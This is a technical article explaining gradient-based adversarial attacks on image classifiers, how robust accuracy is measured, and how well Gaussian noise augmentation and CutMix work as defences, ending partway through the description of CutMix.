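# Gaussian noise augmentation and CutMix as defences against adversarial attacks

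## Adversarial inputs, gradient attacks and how defences are tested

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures can fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. Researchers have proposed or tested two changes to training, Gaussian noise augmentation and CutMix, as defences. Gaussian noise augmentation adds random noise to the training pictures and leaves their labels unchanged. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each picture occupies.

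The alteration is often too small for a person to see, but it causes far more errors than much larger random noise. It can also remain effective when the picture is copied imperfectly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which still got a large fraction of them wrong. These attacks happen at test time, after the classifier has been trained, whereas in poisoning an attacker tampers with the training data.

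Researchers study adversarial inputs to improve security and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. For example, a system that fails on one input in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random trials. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who searches for failures on purpose gives a much better idea of the worst case, whether or not anyone would ever mount the attack.

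### The gradient and the budget

A network with weights θ turns an input x into a probability for each class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes all the entries in a single pass, so the attacker can quickly find which way to change each of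 thousands of pixel values.

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore limit the change to a perturbation budget ε, measured in one of two norms.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1, and the usual L∞ budget for small pictures is 8/255. No value may then move by more than 8 of the 255 levels, or about 0.031 on the rescaled range. (Papers that keep the original scale write the same budget as ε = 8.)

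The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour images in ten classes, is 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes this figure from a public leaderboard. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses 128/255, or about 0.502.

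The L∞ and L2 budgets allow different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Under the L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by the full 0.031 at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Under that L2 budget, the attacker can change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each.

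Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that neither norm matches what real attackers can do. They defend using the norms on the grounds that the limits are exact, and that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Passing the test does not show that a classifier will withstand those attacks.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

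x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack computes the gradient once and takes a single step. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear classifier shows why this can work with such small changes. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. For a picture of class A the loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. Each of these moves pushes the score down, and with ε = 8/255 the total is

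(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A picture with a score of 0.9 changes class, although no pixel value has moved by more than 0.031. (The sum assumes that no value runs into the limits of black or white on the way.)

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and the signs of the 3,072 changes are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.02. The best possible attack within the L2 budget of 0.5 would shift it by about 0.28, which partly explains why researchers regard that budget as the milder of the two. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the shift equals ε times the mean absolute weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

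For a linear classifier, no other change within the L∞ budget does more harm than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave in a largely linear way, and FGSM did fool the networks they tried. One network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption behind this explanation, that a picture and its FGSM counterpart lie in a region where the network is linear, and found that they do not. The network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The sum above therefore illustrates how tiny changes add up, but it does not fully explain how deep networks behave.

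If the network bends between the clean picture and the edge of the budget, a gradient computed at the clean picture goes stale along the way. The basic iterative method, or BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. After each step, clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one level per step and set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FGSM cut their classifier's accuracy roughly in half even at the smallest values of ε, then got little stronger until ε passed 32. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at every ε below 48, and its finer changes left the picture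 recognisable.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses nearly the same update:

x₀ = x + random change within the budget,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, moving to the nearest point that the budget allows. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same as BIM's clipping to the budget. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

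PGD therefore differs from BIM in its starting point. BIM starts from the clean picture, so a second run with the same settings gives the same result. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat the run from new random points and keep any run that succeeds. Researchers call these repeats restarts. Papers don't use the two names consistently. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, describes its BIM as L∞ PGD without the random start, while Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count both kinds of start as PGD, so a paper that reports "PGD" without mentioning the start may have run BIM.

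Restarting PGD from different random points can lower measured accuracy, because a picture counts as lost if even one run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that one run is about as good as another. Restarts can still affect accuracy, however. On one CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 pictures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two designs of vision network and found that three random starts per picture raised the attack's success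 rate on every dataset. The same design remained less robust, so restarts may matter more for the absolute figure than for a ranking.

### What the attacker knows

The budget limits what an attacker may change. A test must also specify what the attacker knows, and three settings are common.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended network, including its weights, and computes gradients on it directly. This assumption follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

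In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the defended network's gradients. They compute adversarial examples on another network, often one they have trained on similar data, and try them on the target. These examples often fool the target even when the two networks have different architectures. Still, a transfer attack is normally weaker than a white-box attack, so if it does better against the same network, something is probably wrong with the white-box attack.

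An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks central to any evaluation and give little weight to defences tested only against standard attacks with default settings. Standard attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. One is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. If the defence includes a detector that flags suspicious inputs, an adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

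*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that authors used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for a range of slightly different assumptions about the attacker. It held that the attacker should, at a minimum, know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the network. Checking what knowledge and access the attacker had is safer than relying on the label.

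### Reading a robust accuracy figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation budget. Ideally, it would be the share that no attack within the budget could make the network misclassify, but this is usually infeasible to compute for a large network. The measured value is an upper bound on that share, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

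Mądry and colleagues' results for a single CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD show how much measured accuracy under attack can vary. The L∞ budget was ε = 8/255 throughout.

| Attack | Steps | Network on which the attacker computed gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The defended network | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | The defended network | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | The defended network | 45.8% |
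| PGD | 7 | A separate copy, trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD | 7 | A copy with plain training | 86.0% |

The defended network has the same weights in every row. Thirteen more steps of PGD lower its accuracy by 4.2 points. Computing the attack on a copy trained without the defence, with the same number of steps, raises the defended network's accuracy by 36 points. A paper that reported only the accuracy under this transferred attack could make the network look almost immune.

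The budget matters just as much. On the leaderboard that Bunzel analysed, the average robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 53.44% at L∞ 8/255 and 76.36% at L2 0.5. Figures measured under different budgets are not comparable, though these two averages also cover different sets of networks. A large enough budget can make a claimed accuracy impossible. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, but an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can already turn every picture into the same flat grey.

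A robust accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless without the attack, budget, number of steps and level of access. Some benchmarks now include some of these details in the name of the measure. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tests networks that outline or locate objects in pictures, labels each score with the norm, ε and the number of attack steps. It stops at 20 steps, on the grounds that this is enough to compare methods. When the absolute figure matters, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves, and trying at least ten random starts. They also warn against relying only on FGSM, which its inventors never meant as a serious test.

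Even careful authors tend to overestimate how robust their defences are. Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that has since become a standard test, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but it fell by more than 30 percentage points for eight others.

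### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence that has best withstood this kind of retesting is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, mixing clean and attacked pictures in equal parts, and their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD, aiming to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most for each training picture, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on that worst case. PGD only approximates the worst case, so the method does not prove that no adversarial example remains. It is nevertheless the standard against which any defence that needs less computation has to be compared. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel lists at L∞ 8/255, the best keeps 75.28% robust accuracy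 under AutoAttack. However, these networks are less accurate on clean pictures, trailing plainly trained ones of the same or similar architecture by 7.59 points on average. Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Rebuffi and colleagues run ten PGD steps for each update of the weights, and each step needs its own gradient. Adding noise to a picture or pasting in a rectangle needs no extra gradient, so even a modest gain in robustness from either would require almost no additional computing time.

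## Training on Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise augmentation adds a separate random number to every colour value in a training picture. The numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the person training the network chooses. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.05 typically moves a value by about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale, which looks like mild grain.

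Adding Gaussian noise to training pictures was already standard in computer vision when Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed it as a defence in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each picture, usually one, and leaves it easy to fool in the others, while random noise would cover many directions. They also expected Gaussian noise in particular to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from a training picture.

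### The method

Plain training minimises the average loss over the training pictures. Zantedeschi and colleagues minimise the average loss over the pictures and over random changes to them:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ],  δ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here the first E is an average over pictures and labels, and the second is an average over the noise δ. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, replaces the inner average with a maximum over all changes within the budget.

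Nobody can compute the inner average exactly, so the method estimates it from N noisy copies of each picture:

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(θ, x + δᵢ, y)

The estimate approaches the true average as N grows. Zantedeschi and colleagues used ten copies per picture, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Drawing random numbers takes much less computation than generating adversarial examples, so they described the overhead as practically nil. However, the network also has to train on the ten extra copies, which makes each pass through the data about eleven times as long. Adding fresh noise to each picture every time it comes up in training takes less computation, because the dataset stays the same size.

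All three authors later helped write the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, and the library includes their method. The method can either add noisy copies to a dataset or add noise to the existing images, and it is mostly meant for the training set. The original defence also capped the output of each unit in the network. The results below are for noise without the cap unless otherwise noted.

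### What the noise adds to the loss

A second-order expansion shows what training on noise does to a network. For a small change δ, the loss near a picture x is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient ∇ₓL, the slope of the loss at x, and H is the Hessian, the table of all the second derivatives of the loss, which gives its curvature.

Now average over the noise. The slope term disappears, because each value is as likely to go up as down. In the curvature term, the products of noise on two different values also average to zero, since the noise on one is independent of the noise on the other. Only the squares remain, and each averages σ². The result is

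E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, or the total curvature of the loss over all input values. Training on noise is therefore roughly the same as plain training with a curvature penalty that grows with the square of σ.

At first sight this looks unpromising as a defence. FGSM exploits the slope, and the slope has dropped out. It comes back through the shape of the loss function. Take a classifier with two classes and a score s, which gives the true class a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the score is linear near the picture, the trace under the cross-entropy loss is

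tr(H) = p(1 − p) · ‖∇ₓs‖²

so the penalty falls on the squared gradient of the score. A smaller gradient means that a given change to the picture moves the score less, whether the change is random or chosen by an attacker. Christopher Bishop derived a result of this kind in 1995, in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. He showed that, for small noise and a squared-error loss, training on noisy inputs amounts to adding a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's outputs. Statisticians call such penalties Tikhonov regularisation, and they use them to make a fitted function smoother.

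The penalty has two weaknesses as a defence. First, it almost vanishes on pictures that the network already classifies with confidence, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the network is undecided to about 0.01 when it gives the true class a probability of 0.99. Second, shrinking the gradient doesn't necessarily make the network harder to attack. An attacker has to move the picture across the boundary between the classes, and in a linear classifier the distance to that boundary is the score divided by the length of the gradient. Halving every weight halves both the score and the gradient, so the boundary doesn't move.

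The expansion is only a rough guide when the noise is large, such as at σ = 0.3, or when the network's slope changes over short distances, because the terms it leaves out can then matter.

### Average noise and the worst case

The linear classifier from the previous section, with 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01, shows how weak the penalty can be. A picture with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.34. Noise with σ = 0.05 raises the average loss by about 0.00008, while FGSM with an L∞ budget of 8/255 raises the loss by 0.38, almost 5,000 times as much.

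The difference comes from direction, because only movement along the weight vector changes a linear classifier's score. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so with σ = 0.05 it typically moves the picture by 0.05 along the weight vector, however many inputs there are. An L∞ attack can move the picture entirely along the weight vector, by a Euclidean distance of up to ε√n for n inputs. At ε = 8/255 that is the 1.74 worked out earlier, or about 35 standard deviations of the noise.

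The noisy picture is nevertheless farther from the original than the attacked picture is, at a distance of about σ√n = 2.77 compared with 1.74. Almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the score.

*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki et al., 2019) reports a similar contrast for a plainly trained MNIST network with 99.3% clean accuracy. The network correctly classified 72.3% of digits under random Gaussian noise with an L2 size listed as 20. Its accuracy was 13.7% under 40-step PGD with an L∞ bound of 0.1, which can change a digit by at most 2.8 in L2 distance.

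This geometry also limits what a model can learn from training on noise. Suppose the boundary is straight and lies 0.5 from a picture, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.05, a noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise reaches ten standard deviations in that direction. The probability of this is about 10⁻²³, too small for it to happen in any training run. Once the boundary is a few standard deviations away, the noisy data does almost nothing to push it farther.

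Ten noisy copies of a picture cover only ten directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and each is typically about 89 degrees from the direction an attacker would choose. Covering many directions with noise therefore helps less than it might seem to. Adversarial training may cover only one direction per picture, but it uses one chosen to increase the model's error.

Zantedeschi and colleagues illustrated their argument with two toy datasets in two dimensions, one with a circular class inside the other class and one with two interlocking half-moons. On these datasets, training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 made confidence change more smoothly than training with adversarial examples or uniform noise did. Random points fill the area around each training point in two dimensions, but not in 3,072. With σ = 0.05, nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell between 2.66 and 2.88 from the original,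 so the network is trained on hardly any points between the original and the shell. Varying σ from picture to picture adds copies at those shorter distances.

### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the best case for noise training in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly noisy images are signs of the same problem. If so, reducing one should reduce the other.

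They start with a linear classifier. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of a picture that the classifier gets wrong when the noise has standard deviation σ. The distance d from the clean picture to the nearest error is then exactly

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.54 away at that noise level. A classifier that makes only one mistake in a hundred on large random changes can therefore have an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

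Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still held for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with plain training and with Gaussian augmentation, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most pictures, the nearest error PGD found was about as far away as the linear formula predicted from the network's errors in noise.

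The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the connection a firmer basis. For any classifier with an error rate of μ below one half on noisy copies of a picture, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this bound when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary, and it is smaller for every other arrangement with the same error rate. A network that often misclassifies noisy pictures therefore cannot be robust around them, whatever its architecture or training.

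However, the theorem sets a maximum distance to the boundary but no minimum. A low error rate in noise allows the boundary to be far away but does not guarantee it, because a pocket of errors can be very close to a picture and still be too small for random noise to hit. Noise training directly addresses how often errors occur, but it addresses their distance only to the extent that the boundary is fairly flat.

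The measurements fit this reading. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased how much noise the networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the link between noise tolerance and distance. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small attacks better than a plain network but did no better in noise.

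Noise training doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. If the network misclassifies 22.5% of the noisy copies of a single image, then by the theorem the median L2 distance from those copies to the nearest error is at most 0.11, less than a quarter of the usual L2 budget.

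The benefit also doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on a benchmark of corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, mostly because accuracy on the noise corruptions rose by more than 25 points. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on altered contrast. The network was 57% accurate on pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate after those pictures were JPEG-compressed, a change people can barely see.

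Ford and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check on other defences. Several published methods that had failed against stronger attacks also did not improve accuracy in noise, so the check would have exposed them early. The check is not useful for judging Gaussian augmentation, which improves accuracy in noise by design.

### What the 2017 tests measured

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested their defence on a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier that applies the same small filters across an image. Their main comparison used transfer attacks computed on an undefended network of a different design. The FGSM attacks had a budget of ε = 0.1, about three times the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

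DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, here for at most 100 iterations. JSMA changes the pixels with the most influence on the output, one step at a time. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack solves an optimisation problem to find a small change in L2 distance that makes the network misclassify the image. Random+FGSM adds Gaussian noise, then uses the rest of the perturbation budget for an FGSM step.

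| Attack computed on another network | MNIST, plain | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46% | 98.47% | 51.55% | 59.96% |
| Random+FGSM | 40.70% | 80.25% | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 97.84% | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| JSMA | 97.95% | 98.96% | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| C&W | 93.10% | 97.87% | 77.79% | 76.61% |

On MNIST, the noise-trained network did better than the plain network under every attack. On CIFAR-10, it gained 8.4 points under FGSM but did slightly worse under DeepFool, JSMA and C&W. The paper says that its methods consistently made the CIFAR-10 network more robust than the other defences did. That is correct in this comparison, but under those three attacks the plain network did better than both the noise-trained network and the other defences.

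The plain CIFAR-10 network's scores under those attacks are within one point of each other, which suggests that the attacks had little effect. All three make changes just large enough to fool the network they were computed on, and such changes often fail on another network. The small losses after noise training may therefore reflect slightly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures more than any loss of robustness, and they are not evidence that robustness improved.

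The largest improvements in the table, under Random+FGSM, are the hardest to interpret. The attack's first stage uses noise with a range of 0.05, equal to the σ used to train the CIFAR-10 network, so part of the attack is a kind of noise that the defended network was trained on and the plain one was not. For budgets up to 0.05, nothing is left for the FGSM step, and the attack is pure Gaussian noise. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, this noise did less damage than FGSM alone.

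Zantedeschi and colleagues also tested the defended networks with white-box attacks. In one test, they increased the FGSM change until the prediction flipped, and recorded the size of the change as a fraction of the picture's Euclidean length. The average was 0.202 for the plain network, 0.226 with FGSM adversarial training and 0.440 with noise training. This is the strongest result in the paper, but the test measures distance only along the direction that FGSM picks, and a smaller change in another direction may also flip the prediction. The comparison also used one-step adversarial training, which is much weaker than training on PGD.

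Zantedeschi and colleagues' last piece of evidence is local loss sensitivity, the average length of the loss gradient over the test pictures. On MNIST, noise training reduced it by 60%, from 0.0609 to 0.0244, as expected from the derivation above. They use it to estimate the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change anywhere. But an average at clean pictures can be far below that maximum, which is what matters to an attacker.

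Their figures also show that sensitivity is a poor guide to robustness. When they added the cap on each unit's output to noise training, sensitivity rose to 0.0753, above that of the plain network, but a larger FGSM change was needed to flip a prediction (0.471, up from 0.440). The direct attacks all used a single gradient direction, and the paper has no white-box results for BIM or PGD.

### Tests on medical pictures

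Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran one of the few tests of noise training alone against a multi-step attack. They trained a large network, Inception-ResNet-v2, on 90,000 chest X-rays to detect signs of disease. They then attacked 200 other X-rays with five steps of BIM, once with an L∞ limit and once with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes.

Without an attack, accuracy was 74% for the plain network and 75% for the noise-trained one. Under either version of BIM, both scored 0%. The attack turned every correct answer into a wrong one, whereas guessing would get about half right on a task with two classes. Although the test used only 200 pictures, the true accuracy under attack is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

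Noise training clearly failed this test, although the paper gives the number of steps but not ε, so the attack's strength is unknown. With a large enough ε, any defence would score zero. This attack did not defeat every defence, however. Rounding colour values to fewer levels, which also takes little compute, kept 54% accuracy under L∞ BIM, though rounding interferes with gradients and may have weakened the attack. The classifier was also mediocre before the attack, so many X-rays probably lay close to the decision boundary, where any attack succeeds easily.

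Li and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, obtained a more favourable result, but with a weaker attack, FGSM. They trained a network to tell benign from malignant tumours in microscope images of breast tissue, then trained a second copy on images with Gaussian noise. On 91 malignant test images, FGSM reduced the plain network's accuracy from 98.90% to 10.99% and the noise-trained network's accuracy from 96.70% to 27.47%.

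Noise training raised the number of pictures classified correctly under attack from 10 to 25. Without an attack, the noise-trained network missed three cancers and the plain one missed one. Li and Liu concede that the gain under attack may not look substantial, but they count it as evidence of better security. That conclusion is too strong, because their article gives no value for ε or σ, the attack takes only one step, and it still made the noise-trained network miss 66 of the 91 cancers.

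A multi-step attack would probably have done more damage. On the plain MNIST network of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy to 9.7%, and five steps of BIM with the same budget reduced it to 0.7%. The two medical studies used different networks, images and possibly budgets, so they do not contradict each other. Noise training can correct some of the errors caused by a one-step attack and still give no protection against a five-step attack.

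### Results under PGD

Ford and colleagues tested noise-trained networks with a stronger attack, 100 steps of PGD with a step size of ε/25. They found that noise training moderately improved robustness to small changes, but adversarial training improved it more. So although noise training failed completely on chest X-rays, it can move the boundary far enough to withstand some PGD attacks, at least on other data and with other budgets.

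A more recent test gave much the same result. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attacked the network with FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.2. They mainly studied noise added inside the network and included Gaussian augmentation for comparison.

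Preble and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation with σ = 0.45 did about as well as their own method against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Their method kept roughly 55% accuracy under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10. They acknowledge that Gaussian augmentation generally protects better than their method at low to medium perturbation budgets.

They added noise during evaluation as well as training, so this did not test noise training alone. Noise at test time is itself a defence, and a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input can give a provable guarantee of robustness. The noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable unless the attacker averages them over many draws. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also includes PGD, but it combines noise at test time with adversarial training.

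The experiments with noise inside the network support the argument about direction. Preble and colleagues recorded how an attack shifted the signals at one layer, then added noise with the same pattern of variation at that layer and retrained the later layers. They compared this shaped noise with noise of the same average variance that was equally strong in every direction. In the second layer, under AutoPGD at ε = 0.16, accuracy was 33% with shaped noise, 4% with unshaped noise and 0% with none. Shaping the noise did not help in the first layer, where accuracy at ε = 0.10 was 49% with shaped noise and 50% with unshaped noise.

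The linear calculation also helps explain why noise looks like a better defence on small greyscale images than on CIFAR-10. The table compares ε√n, the largest shift an L∞ attack can produce along a linear classifier's weights, with the σ used in training. It treats the budgets of Preble and colleagues as per-pixel limits.

| Pictures | Values per picture | σ | ε | Largest shift | Shift divided by σ |
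|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5.54 | 111 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.05 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 35 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.80 | 9.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.80 | 6.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 2.5 |

In the last row, about one noisy copy in 160 moves as far along the weights as the attack does, so training regularly includes changes that large, whereas in the first two rows it never does. Real networks are not linear, and the datasets differ in other ways, but the order of the rows matches the results, with broad gains on the greyscale pictures and gains mostly limited to FGSM on CIFAR-10.

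Larger images make the problem worse. The breast-tissue images had 150,528 values each, so an attack at 8/255 could move an image by about 12 in the direction of a linear classifier's weights. Matching the last row of the table would take a σ of almost 5, while the whole range from black to white is 1.

Raising σ is not an easy remedy, even on CIFAR-10. In *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022) trained networks on that dataset with σ = 1.0. They measured how consistently each network described pictures of a class it had never seen, a property they found to be related to robustness, but they did not measure accuracy under attack. Noise training made little difference to one of their two measures in seven of eight architectures, while adversarial training improved it in seven. They suggest that so much noise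 hides the features a network needs to learn, and they group Gaussian augmentation with the weaker defences.

Adversarial training also did better in the 2026 test. Under PGD at ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a network trained on data that was 80% adversarial examples kept 74% accuracy, while one trained with shaped noise kept 57%. Gaussian augmentation had roughly matched the shaped noise at moderate budgets.

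## Training on CutMix images

CutMix changes a training image far more visibly than Gaussian noise does, because it replaces a rectangle of the image with part of another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) designed it to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary images, and tested it only briefly against an adversarial attack.

CutMix combines two older augmentations, Cutout and Mixup. Cutout blanks out a square of the training image and keeps the label, which forces the network to use the rest of the image but wastes the blanked pixels. Mixup blends two whole images, and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix removes a region as Cutout does, fills it with a patch from another training image, and mixes the labels as Mixup does.

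### The algorithm

From pictures x_A and x_B with labels y_A and y_B, CutMix makes a new training example:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

The mask M is 0 at every pixel inside the rectangle and 1 at every pixel outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The new picture therefore shows B inside the rectangle and A everywhere else. Each label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, and λ is the share of the picture's area that shows A.

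To build the example, the program first draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Yun and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiments, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The program then picks a random point in the picture as the centre of the rectangle and sets the sides to

r_w = W·√(1 − λ),  r_h = H·√(1 − λ)

where W and H are the width and height of the picture. The square root makes the area of the rectangle come out at 1 − λ of the whole. Finally, the program copies the same rectangle from B, which is another picture in the batch being processed.

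If λ = 0.75 is drawn for a 32 by 32 picture of a dog, the patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, because its sides are √(1 − λ) = 0.5 times as long as the picture's. If the patch comes from a picture of a cat, the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. But if the patch's centre lies four pixels from the left edge and four from the top, the patch would extend four pixels past both edges, so the program clips it to 12 by 12. It then covers 144 of the 1,024 pixels, and the program recalculates the label as 0.86 dog and 0.14 cat.

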